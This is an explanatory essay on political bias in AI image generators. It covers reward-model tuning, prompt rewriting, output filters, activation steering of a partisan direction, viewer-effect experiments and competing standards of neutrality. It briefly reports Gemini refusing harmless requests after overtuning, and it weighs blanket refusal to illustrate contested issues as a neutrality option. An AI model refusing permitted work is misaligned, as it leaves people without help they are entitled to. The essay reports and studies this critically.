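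A filter for violence could distort generated images about gun policy in much the same way. It would probably remove more photographs of shootings than of hunters, so a generator trained on the remaining pictures might make gun ownership look more peaceful. OpenAI still filters its training data, but the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports no test of how the filtering affects images of political subjects.

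### Tuning for pictures that people like

Developers often tune a trained generator with a reward model, a separate model that scores how good a picture is or how well it fits the prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores also favour certain kinds of people.

They left the generator and the prompt unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which the picture develops:

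best noise = the ε that maximises R(G(ε, p), p)

Here p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the picture the generator makes from the noise ε, and R is the reward model's score. Software changes the noise in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. The prompts in this test specified no race or gender, so raising a neutral quality score would not have required changing either in the picture.

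After optimisation with the reward models ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the images that started with a Black person as showing a White person. With ImageReward, it labelled 39 percent of the images that started with a woman as male. Another reward model, VQAScore, ranked pictures of White people above pictures of Black people for flattering descriptions and below them for unflattering ones.

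This is strong evidence about the reward models' preferences, but weaker evidence about the generators people use. Searching for the highest-scoring version of a single picture may exaggerate preferences that ordinary tuning would only partly pass on. A developer could measure the effect by running the same prompts before and after tuning. A comparison in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, a 2025 study of bias in video generators, can trace the preferences back further. It evaluates three reward models alongside CLIP, the model all three were built from. A preference that CLIP already has can't have come from the later ratings, while one that appears only in the reward models probably did.

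Tuning an image model on raters' preferences could introduce a political lean even if no one involved is thinking about politics. If raters like sunlight and smiling faces, the tuned model might show migrants as a cheerful family instead of tired people at a fence, and coders might count that image as favouring immigration.

### Rewriting the request and filtering the result

Many recent generators use a language model to interpret the user's request. The language model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, gave 1,024 prompts to four generators of this kind and four without such a language model. The generators with the language model produced images that were more skewed in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. On its own, this is weak evidence that the language model causes the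 difference, because the two groups also differ in their training data and design.

The better test was to remove only the system prompt. This weakened the gender associations in the numbers that guide the drawing. When the researchers decoded those numbers into text, they also found far fewer gendered words. So for a prompt such as "a botanist", some of the gender bias had entered before the generator drew anything.

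The decoded text and the pictures agreed on demographic attributes in 64 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance, since text and pictures that both default to men will often match. Park and colleagues found more direct evidence by having the language model replace the standing instructions with new ones, written for each prompt, that warned against likely stereotypes. The pictures became less skewed, although the image generator was unchanged.

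When a chatbot writes a whole new prompt, an auditor can run an even simpler test by sending both the user's words and the chatbot's version to two different generators. If the pictures from both generators lean only when the chatbot's version is used, the rewriting is responsible. Motoki and colleagues' results suggest that this test is worth trying. The judges who read only ChatGPT's prompts found about the same left–right gap as the judge who saw the pictures, so much of the gap was probably already in the text.

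Prompt rewriting has since become harder to audit. OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that can search the live web and reason before it makes a picture. A picture about a border dispute could now depend on which articles the search returned that day, so an auditor would need to know the search results as well as the prompt.

Filters on finished pictures can produce a lean even if the generator has none. Suppose a generator responds to a neutral prompt about guns with 50 hunting scenes and 50 candlelit vigils, and a filter blocks 30 percent of the hunting scenes because they show weapons. Users receive 35 hunting scenes and 50 vigils, so 59 percent of the pictures are vigils. The company can detect this by comparing the pictures before and after filtering, but outsiders usually can't unless they can run the generator with the filter off.

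### Copying or exaggerating the web

Developers can say that a generator only reflects what is online. Comparing its pictures with image search results is one way to test this. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* compares 16,000 images on 160 topics, made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, with 8,000 images collected from Google using the same prompts. People labelled the images.

For flattering descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", both generators drew Western places 99 percent of the time. Google's results were about 62 percent Western, 30 percent Asian and 8 percent Middle Eastern. The search results also showed much less racial bias than the generated pictures. But Google, like the generators, mostly showed men for unflattering traits, actions and emotions, so the skew toward men may well come from the web.

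The difference between 62 and 99 percent may not be exaggeration, because Google's results aren't the generators' training data. Google ranks pictures by its own rules, and its results in 2025 could differ a great deal from the images a company collected years earlier. Stable Diffusion learned from images with English captions, which may have been much more Western than Google's results. If 95 percent of the beautiful towns in its training data were Western, it exaggerated very little.

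A comparison with the actual training data can mislead too. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made one for 62 occupations, using this measure:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Amplification is |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. If 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10 percent of the generated ones are, amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

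Most of this amplification disappeared when the researchers chose training captions that resembled the prompts. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics mentioned their gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The prompts didn't mention gender, so the fair comparison was with captions that didn't mention it either. Leaving out captions with gender words reduced the amplification to 8.7 points, and further limiting the comparison to the captions closest in wording to the prompts reduced it to 4.4.

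An audit of political pictures would have the same problem. Captions such as "violent protest" and "silent protest" specify details that the prompt "a protest" does not, so pictures with those captions are a poor baseline for that prompt. For this early generator, at least, copying explains most of the gender skew, and exaggeration explains a smaller part. The comparison with Google doesn't settle whether the same is true of places.

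*Hidden Bias in the Machine* also has figures for "Democrat" and "Republican". Stable Diffusion drew the Democrats as 64 percent White and 66 percent male, and the Republicans as 100 percent White and 86 percent male. Flux-1 drew only White men for both parties. All its Republicans were elderly and overweight, while 10 percent of its Democrats were elderly and 40 percent were overweight. If a newspaper ran such pictures side by side, Republican readers could reasonably take them as a mild caricature. The paper gives no Google figures for the party labels, so it can't show whether the caricature was already on the web or the generator exaggerated it.

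### What developers add

Balestri's 2026 audit found that two competing image generators had similar defaults for race but different ones for gender. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Software classed 95.9 percent of the people drawn by Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as White, and 96.9 percent of those drawn by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. But 93.7 percent of Gemini's people were women, compared with 29.4 percent of GPT's. If both generators simply copied the web, their gender defaults should be similar too.

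The two generators agreed more on perceived race than on skin tone. Both mostly drew light skin, but Gemini's was darker on average for all four prompts. For "a person", the averages on a ten-point scale from light to dark were 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT. Balestri notes that makeup and warm lighting may account for some of the darker readings in pictures of women. The same software classified race in both generators' images, so any tendency to label ambiguous faces "White" would make the two look more alike.

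The difference in gender is too large to dismiss as measurement error. Web images also don't explain Gemini's default well, since 42 percent of the people detected in LAION-400M are men and 35 percent are women. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, while OpenAI stayed closer to the web. That is possible, but the audit treated both systems as black boxes, so a different choice of training images or a reward model that scored women's faces higher would fit the results equally well.

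GPT drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" but women 72.5 percent of the time for "someone". A company that deliberately set a male or female default would be unlikely to choose one that reversed with the wording of the prompt. More likely, these words appear with different kinds of pictures in the training data, or the system interprets them differently before drawing.

Companies have tried to correct such defaults. In 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were twelve times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

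Google's attempt ended in a political controversy. In February 2024, it gave its Gemini app the ability to generate pictures of people. Users soon circulated the results, including pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and many conservatives accused the company of bias against White people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

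In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, writes that the company had tuned Gemini's image generation to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan adds that Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, and that Google didn't want it to refuse pictures of any particular group.

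Google's account is good evidence that a developer's correction can change pictures in ways the developer didn't intend. It doesn't identify the stage at which this happened, because "tuning" could mean changing the model, its instructions or both. Google also had an obvious interest in presenting its failure as a technical mistake. Whatever Google intended, the people who objected saw a stance on diversity in the pictures. Keeping the old default would not have avoided politics either, because other users would have objected to football teams made up entirely of White men.

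Two years later, none of the 1,600 people in Balestri's Gemini pictures was classed as Black. The audit used a newer generator through Google's API, and the app may add its own instructions, so this result doesn't prove that Google abandoned the correction.

### A political direction inside the model

The studies above compare a system's inputs with its outputs, but researchers can also examine the calculations in between. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang (2026) searched a model's internal activity for a left–right political direction and then used that direction to change images.

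While a language model processes text, each of its many attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input, produces a list of numbers called an activation. Zhang gave language models an unfinished sentence about each member of the 116th US Congress, ending "In 2019, [name] said that", and recorded the activations at the end. Each member also had a DW-NOMINATE score, which places legislators between −1 (liberal) and 1 (conservative) according to their votes. For every attention head, Zhang then fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts the score from the activation:

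θ = the direction that minimises Σ(yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation for legislator i, yᵢ is the legislator's score, and θ·xᵢ is the prediction, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The first part of the formula is the total squared error. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the probe could fit the quirks of a few hundred legislators instead of a general pattern. The resulting θ is the direction in which the activation changes as the legislator becomes more conservative.

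Zhang used this direction to score images in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that converts image patches into the same kind of internal numbers as words. Each patch's score was the average of θ·x over the attention heads that had best predicted ideology, and the image's score was the average of its patch scores. The probe was fitted without any images.

For 550 official portraits, the image scores correlated at 0.54 with the legislators' voting scores. For 1,367 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, including crowds, graphics and memes, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging each member's image scores. The image and voting scores therefore shared about 29 percent of their variation for the portraits and 34 percent for the Twitter images.

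These results show that something the model learned about politicians in text also applies to pictures of them. But as Zhang acknowledges, Qwen3-VL may have recognised some of the faces and used what it already knew about those politicians. The probe was trained on the names of members of the same Congress. Democrats in Congress also include more women and non-white members than Republicans do, so the scores could partly reflect appearance. Testing little-known candidates, matched for race and sex, would help to rule out both explanations.

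Zhang also scored 25,000 ordinary photographs from the website Unsplash. City crowds, public transport and Pride imagery scored as liberal, while cowboys, petrol stations and herds of cattle scored as conservative. The photographs had no political labels to check these scores against. The cattle result suggests that Zhang's method, like classifiers trained on partisan sources, can mistake a rural setting for a political position.

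The intervention used a different model, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece with the same network that it uses for text. While it drew, Zhang added the direction to the activations of selected attention heads:

x_steered = x + α × σ × θ

σ is the usual spread of that head's activations, and it keeps the change in proportion to them. α sets the strength and direction of the change, where negative values push left and positive values push right. The prompt stayed the same.

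For the prompt "A politician", pushing left produced softer, more relaxed faces, while pushing right produced stiffer posture and more severe expressions. For "Hillary Clinton", the leftward picture showed her under bright spotlights, with a crowd close by, in a high-collared Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Communist China. The rightward picture was darker and showed her in a heavy black leather jacket. Viewers infer a stance partly from pose, lighting and clothing, and these changed even though neither prompt specified a political leaning.

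The evidence consists of a few example pictures, and the thesis reports no counts or coder ratings. It also doesn't compare the results with a random direction of the same size, which would show whether any change that large makes a picture darker or stranger. The Clinton pictures used strengths of 100 in each direction. In Zhang's text experiments, strengths of 30 often produced incoherent sentences, though the models were different and the scales may not be comparable. The correlations for portraits and posted images came from Qwen3-VL, so they don't confirm that the direction means the same thing in Janus-Pro.

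A single American left–right axis is also too crude for contested issues, because it has no separate place for someone who supports both gun rights and open borders. The Zhongshan suit suggests that the direction includes associations well beyond votes in Congress, since few American liberals wear one.

Above all, steering shows that a direction can change a picture, not that it causes the lean in ordinary pictures. A driver can turn a car by pulling on the wheel, but if the car drifts left by itself, the cause may be a flat tyre. A better test is to remove the direction and see whether the lean disappears. With θ scaled to length 1, the formula is

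x_removed = x − (θ·x) × θ

which subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) tried this kind of removal with text, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing the model along this direction could reverse its position on Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance. Removing the direction turned a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a neutral description, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model, that partisanship may need more than one direction, or that later calculations may restore what Tam removed.

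A similar experiment with images would use neutral prompts on contested issues to generate three sets of pictures: one from the unchanged model, one with the political direction removed and one with a random direction removed. Coders from both parties would label all the pictures without knowing which set each came from. If the lean shrank only when the political direction was removed, that direction would be part of the cause. Researchers would still have to compare the model before and after tuning to learn whether the direction's influence came from the training captions or the developer.

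## Effects of slanted pictures on viewers

A political slant that coders can measure may have no effect on the people who see the pictures. Someone who looks at a generated picture of a crowd at a border might recognise it as an argument against immigration, feel afraid, or come to want fewer immigrants, but these effects don't always occur together. A supporter of immigration could find the picture both biased and frightening and still want as many visas as before. In the 1973 newscast experiment, students rated a politician as more powerful when the camera was lower, though few noticed the angle.

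*Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments* (Geise and Xu, 2025) reviewed 552 articles on visual framing and found 72 empirical studies of its effects. There is less evidence on generated pictures. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes research on their persuasiveness as very limited.

### Victims or militants

*A Clearer Picture* (Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) separated the effect of a news picture from the effect of the text beside it. The 1,082 American participants read or saw coverage of the conflict in the Central African Republic, which most of them knew little about. One photograph showed victims to stress the obligation to help, and another showed militants to stress the risks of getting involved. One article stressed the obligation, another stressed the risks, and a third was neutral.

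Participants saw a photograph alone for ten seconds, an article alone, or one of the six combinations. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for military intervention and how likely they were to discuss the conflict, donate, sign a petition or protest.

Among the 230 people who saw only a photograph, support for intervention averaged 4.43 for those shown victims and 4.09 for those shown militants. Intended action averaged 3.16 and 2.75, respectively. Both gaps are a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The articles alone made no significant difference, except to support for intervention among people who already knew a lot about the conflict. However, the groups that read only an article were half as large.

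When people saw an article and a photograph together, only the article affected their opinion. Support averaged 4.66 after the article about obligation and 4.43 after the one about risk, whichever photograph came with it. Of the four kinds of action measured, the photograph affected only the intention to donate, which averaged 2.92 with the photograph of victims and 2.60 with the one of militants. It had no significant effect on the four combined. The donation result could therefore be due to chance, but it remains significant after correction for testing four actions.

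Powell and colleagues attribute the effect of the photographs alone mainly to sympathy, because people who saw the victims felt more sympathy and people who felt more sympathy were more supportive. But participants gave their opinions before they rated their feelings, so some may have reported sympathy to match the support they had just expressed. The study also used only one photograph for each emphasis. Pilot tests had matched the two on qualities such as ambiguity and emotional arousal, but one pair isn't enough to establish that pictures of victims generally have this effect.

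### Partisan pictures beside neutral text

The text in a lesson or an explanatory article may take no side. In *Visual Bias*, Caprini (2023) tested how pictures affect readers of such neutral text. Caprini first used software to find which visual features distinguished pictures in left-leaning American news outlets from those in right-leaning ones. In July 2021, 2,000 Americans then read short, neutral news previews on five issues. Each preview came with a picture typical of Democratic-leaning outlets, Republican-leaning outlets, or neither.

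The gap in the table is how much more Democratic the average answer was after the Democratic-style picture than after the Republican-style one. The police funding scale covers 200 points, and the others cover 100.

| Issue | What respondents judged | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police funding | How large the budget should be | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Iran | Chance that Joe Biden would revive the nuclear deal | 2.0 | 1.8 |
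| Inflation | Chance of a return to pre-pandemic levels within a year | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Covid-19 | Health experts' handling of the pandemic | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Juneteenth | Whether it should be a federal holiday | −0.3 | 1.6 |

The gap on police funding amounts to about $4.5 billion of the $119 billion that state and local governments spent. It is the only gap that would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five issues. The other two clear gaps concern forecasts, and a reader can become more doubtful that Biden will revive the deal without changing her mind about whether he should.

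Before they saw the pictures, Democrats and Republicans differed least on police funding and most on Juneteenth, where the pictures had no detectable effect. People may have firmer views on the issues that divide the parties most. If so, pictures about abortion or gun policy would change few opinions, though five issues are too few to establish the pattern. Caprini also found that readers reacted more to pictures that matched their own party's position, so slanted pictures can widen the gap between the parties' opinions even if the average opinion barely changes.

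These results seem to conflict with those of Powell and colleagues, who found that photographs didn't affect opinion when text appeared beside them. But their estimate has a margin of error of about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or 2.6 percent of the scale's length, and Caprini's three clear gaps were each about 2 percent of the length of their scales. The Amsterdam experiment was too small to detect such effects reliably.

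### All three outcomes in one experiment

Ciccarone (2025), in *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words*, measured perceived slant, emotions and opinions separately. The study used television coverage of a court hearing on a Texas law that lets the state arrest and deport people suspected of crossing the border illegally. Ciccarone combined immigration footage from Fox News or MSNBC with a script from either channel, removed anything that identified the channel, and had the same artificial voices read every script. Each combination came in a 30-second and a two-minute version.

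| Outcome | Fox footage instead of MSNBC footage | Fox script instead of MSNBC script |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant | More Republican, by 0.2 standard deviations | Little or no effect |
| Emotions | More fear, anger and disgust, less sympathy | Little effect |
| Views on immigration policy | No detectable change | More restrictive, after the long version only |
| Donating to a pro-immigrant charity | Less likely, after the short version | Little effect |

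Viewers noticed the slant of the footage and reacted emotionally, but their policy views stayed the same. As in Amsterdam, the text affected opinions and the pictures affected donations. The evidence is stronger because two experiments on different subjects found this pattern. The donation effect is less certain than the others because it appeared only after short clips and mainly among Republicans.

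Ciccarone used a classifier trained on party advertisements to help choose the footage, and Caprini chose pictures by how typical they were of partisan outlets. Scores based on sources can therefore identify images that viewers recognise as partisan or respond to. Neither experiment tested whether human coders' labels do this better.

### Protest as conflict or solidarity

The two protest frames that Kim and Chen coded also seem to affect viewers differently. Kim and Chen summarise a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, in which people who saw coverage of Black Lives Matter protests that stressed solidarity thought better of the protesters and were more willing to get involved than people who saw coverage that stressed conflict. Kim and Chen don't report effect sizes, so their summary shows only the direction of the effect. People can also think better of protesters without changing their views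 on policing.

Kim and Chen also cite Geise, Heck and Panke (2023), *Shiny Happy People Laughing*, for the finding that pictures of conflict with the authorities provoke negative emotions and pictures of unity provoke positive ones. In that study, German students in focus groups discussed protest photographs and rated them from −4 to 4. The study can suggest which features people respond to, but it didn't test whether a picture changed anyone's opinion.

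The same researchers later tracked the eye movements of 143 students who read four neutral articles with protest photographs. In *From news images to action* (Geise, Panke and Heck, 2025), students who reported emotions such as anger, sadness or fascination became more willing to take part in politics. But the average change across all students was 0.006 points on a five-point scale, so decreases in some students offset increases in others. Whether the photograph showed a protest or the grievance behind it made no significant difference.

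Among politically interested students, those who looked at a photograph for longer became more willing to act. But the students decided how long to look, and the study had no control group. Students who already cared about animal rights, for example, might both look longer at a picture of factory farming and respond more strongly to the article.

Emotional reactions also depend on the viewer. Stamps and Mastro (2020), in *The Problem With Protests*, found that racialised news pictures of dramatised unrest provoked emotions that varied with how viewers identified with the groups involved. Averaging over all viewers could therefore hide opposite reactions, much as it can hide differences in how partisans label the same picture.

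### Knowing that a machine made the picture

People often credit machines with objectivity, which could make a slant in a generated picture harder to notice. To test this, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, told some of their 495 participants that a set of pictures came from AI and others that people had made it. Participants thought the AI-labelled pictures were less biased, but only when they showed college students. When the pictures showed older people, the AI label increased moral outrage.

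The experiment examined how social groups are portrayed, not positions on contested issues. The effect of the label depended on who was in the picture, so it is unsafe to assume that viewers would be either more trusting or more suspicious of a generated picture about immigration.

Experiments with text suggest that warning people about an AI's political bias reduces its persuasiveness more than telling them the source is AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, and it persuaded them less if they had read a warning that it favoured the other party. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant difference between labelled and unlabelled policy messages.

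Fake videos of a politician can harm his reputation even among viewers who realise they are fake, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, which describes an experiment with over 3,000 American and Dutch adults. An illustration of gun policy, however, usually lacks the specific damaging statement that a fabricated speech contains.

A slanted picture can also work against the side it favours. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, each with about 250 people, that varied features of pro-environmental appeals, such as angry or happy faces and contrasting images placed together. Some versions made people feel more pressured and persuaded them less. An auditor who knows a picture favours a carbon tax therefore can't assume it makes viewers more likely to want one.

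### Experiments with generated pictures

Most experiments that use AI-generated political pictures do not measure whether the pictures change viewers' political views. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* examines which images people take to be AI-generated. Its 1,800 participants judged images from a pool of forty, half pro-Democratic and half pro-Republican. *Seeing is Deceiving?* uses AI to make protest crowds look larger or smaller and measures people's estimates of their size. A larger crowd can make a cause look more popular, but a viewer who thinks it is popular may still oppose it.

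*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compares an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone and a short text. The video fell short of the researchers' expectations. However, the study does not compare pictures that favour opposite sides.

*Visual Platforms and Generative AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, is the closest to the auditor's question. It used a survey experiment before the 2024 American election and reports that AI-generated visuals shifted people's positions on issues. Its published overview doesn't give the size or direction of the shifts, which are needed to compare them with the effects of news photographs.

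### From news photographs to image generators

Most of the evidence on how pictures affect opinions comes from photographs and news footage. A generated picture doesn't document a real event, so it may change fewer beliefs than a photograph would. Its emotional effect could be just as strong, since people also react to films they know are fiction. An experiment could test this by showing people the same scene as a news photograph, a realistic generated image and a drawing.

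In the experiments, the researchers also chose which picture each person saw, whereas users of an image generator can look at a picture and ask for another. A teacher who wants a balanced lesson may reject a slanted picture, while a campaigner may keep trying until one suits the campaign. These users may be hard to influence because they already know what they want, but their audiences see only the pictures they keep.

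This selection can reduce or increase a generator's lean. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 40 of 100 pictures support stricter gun laws, 25 oppose them and 35 take no side. If users throw away half of the opposing pictures and keep the rest, the lean in the published pictures is 31 points instead of 15. An audit of the generator's output would then underestimate the slant readers see.

The experiments also compare pictures chosen for opposite slants, whereas a leaning generator makes some pictures for each side. Suppose two opposed pictures leave viewers' opinions 2 points apart on a 100-point scale, as in Caprini's clearer results, and each moves viewers 1 point from where a neutral picture would leave them. If 40% of the generator's pictures slant one way and 25% the other, as in its original mixture, the average viewer would move by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 points.

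### Small effects at scale

An average shift of 0.15 points would be almost impossible to detect in an ordinary experiment. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, each of two groups would need about

n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

people. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that is roughly 280,000 people per group. A study of 2,000 people that found nothing would therefore say little about whether the effect exists.

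An effect too small to detect in one viewing could still matter if people see many slanted pictures. Newspapers with different politics choose different photographs, and their slants partly cancel for someone who reads several. If they all used the same image generator, its slant would appear in every newspaper.

How far the effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If each picture moves opinion by the same amount and a share k of the accumulated effect remains when the next picture appears, the total approaches

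maximum shift = effect per picture / (1 − k)

If half the effect remains by the time a person sees the next picture, shifts of 0.15 points per picture never add up to more than 0.3 points. If 95 percent remains, the total approaches 3 points, which could matter in a close referendum. Nobody appears to have measured this fraction, k, for slanted illustrations. Caprini asked for opinions right after people saw the pictures, as did Powell and colleagues.

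Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found in *Registered report* that people judged pictures they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the pictures were genuine or AI-generated. But they showed people the same pictures again, while a generator with a political lean produces different pictures that favour the same side, so the finding may not apply. People can also find a picture credible without adopting its politics.

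Figures on reach don't measure whether slanted pictures change viewers' opinions. *The Meme Is the Message* examined 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 American election and found that being a meme predicted engagement better than being AI-generated did. People share memes they already agree with, so a popular slanted picture may not have changed anyone's mind.

A more practical experiment would start with a much stronger lean than any generator is likely to have. For a month, three groups of news app readers could see neutral articles with illustrations that all favour one side, all favour the other or all favour neither. A week after the last article, they would answer questions about the issues. If the one-sided illustrations had no lasting effect on opinions, a 15-point lean would be very unlikely to have one. If they did have an effect, the researchers could repeat the experiment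 with mixtures closer to what the generator produces.

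## What neutrality could require of an image generator

People could object to a politically biased image generator even if a month of one-sided illustrations changed nobody's opinion. To call a generator biased, they need some idea of what an unbiased one would do. People hold at least six such ideas, and Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the meanings of political neutrality are sometimes incompatible.

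The request "an illustration for an article on gun control" is enough to show the differences. Even this wording isn't quite neutral, since an opponent of stricter laws might say the same article is about gun rights.

### Six answers to one request

A company could refuse to illustrate contested issues at all. The journalist would get a short message instead of a picture, and nobody could say the picture favored one side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) lists refusal among the ways a chatbot can approximate neutrality, and notes that users find it easy to understand. But refusal is also the least useful answer, and someone has to decide which subjects are contested. If the company counted gun control as contested but not hunting, the generator would refuse to illustrate the journalist's article but would still make pictures for a gun shop's hunting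 brochure.

A milder version is to draw something related that avoids the dispute, such as the Capitol in Washington for a request about gun laws. Fisher and colleagues warn that avoidance can still introduce bias. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and a chatbot says only that the current share is 30 percent, some readers will take this as approval of the figure. A picture of the Capitol likewise suggests that gun laws are a matter for Congress, and people who want to leave them to the states would disagree.

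Another standard leaves the politics to the user. In its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI writes that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Applied to images, this means that a generator should make a poster for or against stricter gun laws, depending on which the user requests. The best argument for this is that the person who puts up the poster should decide its message, as with a word processor. But the journalist hasn't chosen a side, so the rule doesn't settle what the generator should draw.

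Treating mirrored requests equally is stricter in one way, because both campaigners' posters must be equally well drawn and respectful, and looser in another, because a generator that refused both would also pass. An auditor can apply this standard without knowing what a perfectly neutral picture looks like. For the journalist's request, the auditor could compare the result with the picture produced for "an illustration for an article on gun rights". If the first picture shows a candlelit vigil and the second a family at a shooting range, both sympathetically, the generator has treated the requests equally, but readers of each article see only one side's picture.

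A generator could instead match public opinion, which would at least keep a company's employees from choosing the target. Motoki and colleagues used a similar baseline when they compared ChatGPT's quiz answers with those of the average American. But the target depends on how the generator matches opinion. Suppose 55 percent of people want stricter gun laws, 30 percent want to keep the present ones and 15 percent want looser ones. The person in the middle wants stricter laws, so matching that person would make every picture lean mildly that way. Matching the whole distribution would produce a mixture of pictures, with a net lean of 40 points towards stricter laws if wanting to keep the present laws counts as neutral. But people who want to keep the present laws also oppose stricter ones, and if they are counted as opponents, the net lean falls to 10 points.

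The middle is even harder to find when there are more than two camps. Sweden has eight parties in parliament, and the halfway point between the Left Party and the Sweden Democrats on taxes is a poor guide to the middle on migration. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the paper on text models introduced earlier, adds that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. It suggests that developers could aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate before they recommend a policy. An assembly on guns might well settle on something neither party proposes, such as better enforcement of existing laws.

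One appealing requirement is that a generator follow established fact, even where it favours one side. Drawing shrinking and growing glaciers in equal numbers to satisfy both sides of the climate debate would mislead people. For the gun control article, though, the facts fit more than one picture. More than half of gun deaths in the United States are suicides, which suggests a man alone at home with a handgun. About a third of American adults own a gun and nearly all of them never shoot anyone, which suggests a locked cabinet in a quiet house. Most of the political choice is whether to depict gun deaths or gun owners.

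Finally, the generator could offer several pictures from different viewpoints, perhaps the vigil, the shooting range and a legislative debate. Fisher and colleagues call the equivalent for text "reasonable pluralism", after the philosopher John Rawls. Offering several pictures gives the journalist the most information and control, but someone must decide which viewpoints are reasonable, and Rawls deliberately left that word vague. If the newspaper has room for only one illustration, its readers still see one viewpoint, now chosen by the journalist.

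A generator can't meet all the standards at once. One that refuses can't serve every side, and one that matches public opinion when one view has a clear majority will give the minority fewer pictures than equal treatment would. A company can still use different standards for different requests. For example, it could fulfill requests that name a side and offer several pictures for those that don't. Fisher and colleagues sketch such a decision tree for text. They think it makes the choices transparent but rigid, and its designer can build a bias into it.

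### The sentence a picture can't add

A chatbot that describes a school shooting can acknowledge the other side without deleting anything, by adding that most gun owners never harm anyone. An image generator can't qualify a picture of a vigil for the victims in this way, because pictures have no standard signs for "most" or "however".

The generator could try to put both sides into one scene, with the family carrying their rifles past the vigil. Viewers would have to work out the connection themselves. Some would conclude that families like this one cause such deaths, and others that gun owners mourn them too. The text equivalent would be two sentences with no conjunction to show how they relate.

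A picture split into two panels comes closer, since many viewers understand a dividing line as a contrast. But panels of equal size don't affect viewers equally. Grieving parents are likely to move people more than a pleasant morning at a shooting range, and making the range more exciting to balance them would be a strange way to achieve neutrality. Two panels also suggest that there are exactly two positions.

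Removing people from the image doesn't solve the problem either. A pistol on a white background could be read as a threat or a product photograph. A caption could supply the missing context, but then the balance would come from the words rather than the image, and the words may be lost when someone copies the picture.

This is why results for chatbots don't carry over easily. When Fisher and colleagues put political opinion questions to four language models, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3 percent of its answers. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and people checked only a small sample, with 75 percent agreement. Still, they show that a text model can often provide some balance within a single answer.

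An image generator has to achieve much of its balance across pictures rather than within each one. The simplest rule is to produce equal numbers for each side, such as 50 vigils and 50 shooting ranges. Fisher and colleagues observe that a language model could be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer. In the vigil and shooting range example, every picture would be slanted. An auditor who saw all 100 would find no lean, but a reader who saw only one could reasonably conclude that the generator was biased.

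### Impossible in full

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they give several reasons why nobody can fully achieve it. Neutrality promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility. A moderate position between left and right is also a political position. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

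Neutrality is also hard to check. An auditor who judges an action by its consequences can't know all of them, and one who judges it by the developer's intentions can't observe those directly. Beyond these philosophical problems, the people who select and rate the training material have biases.

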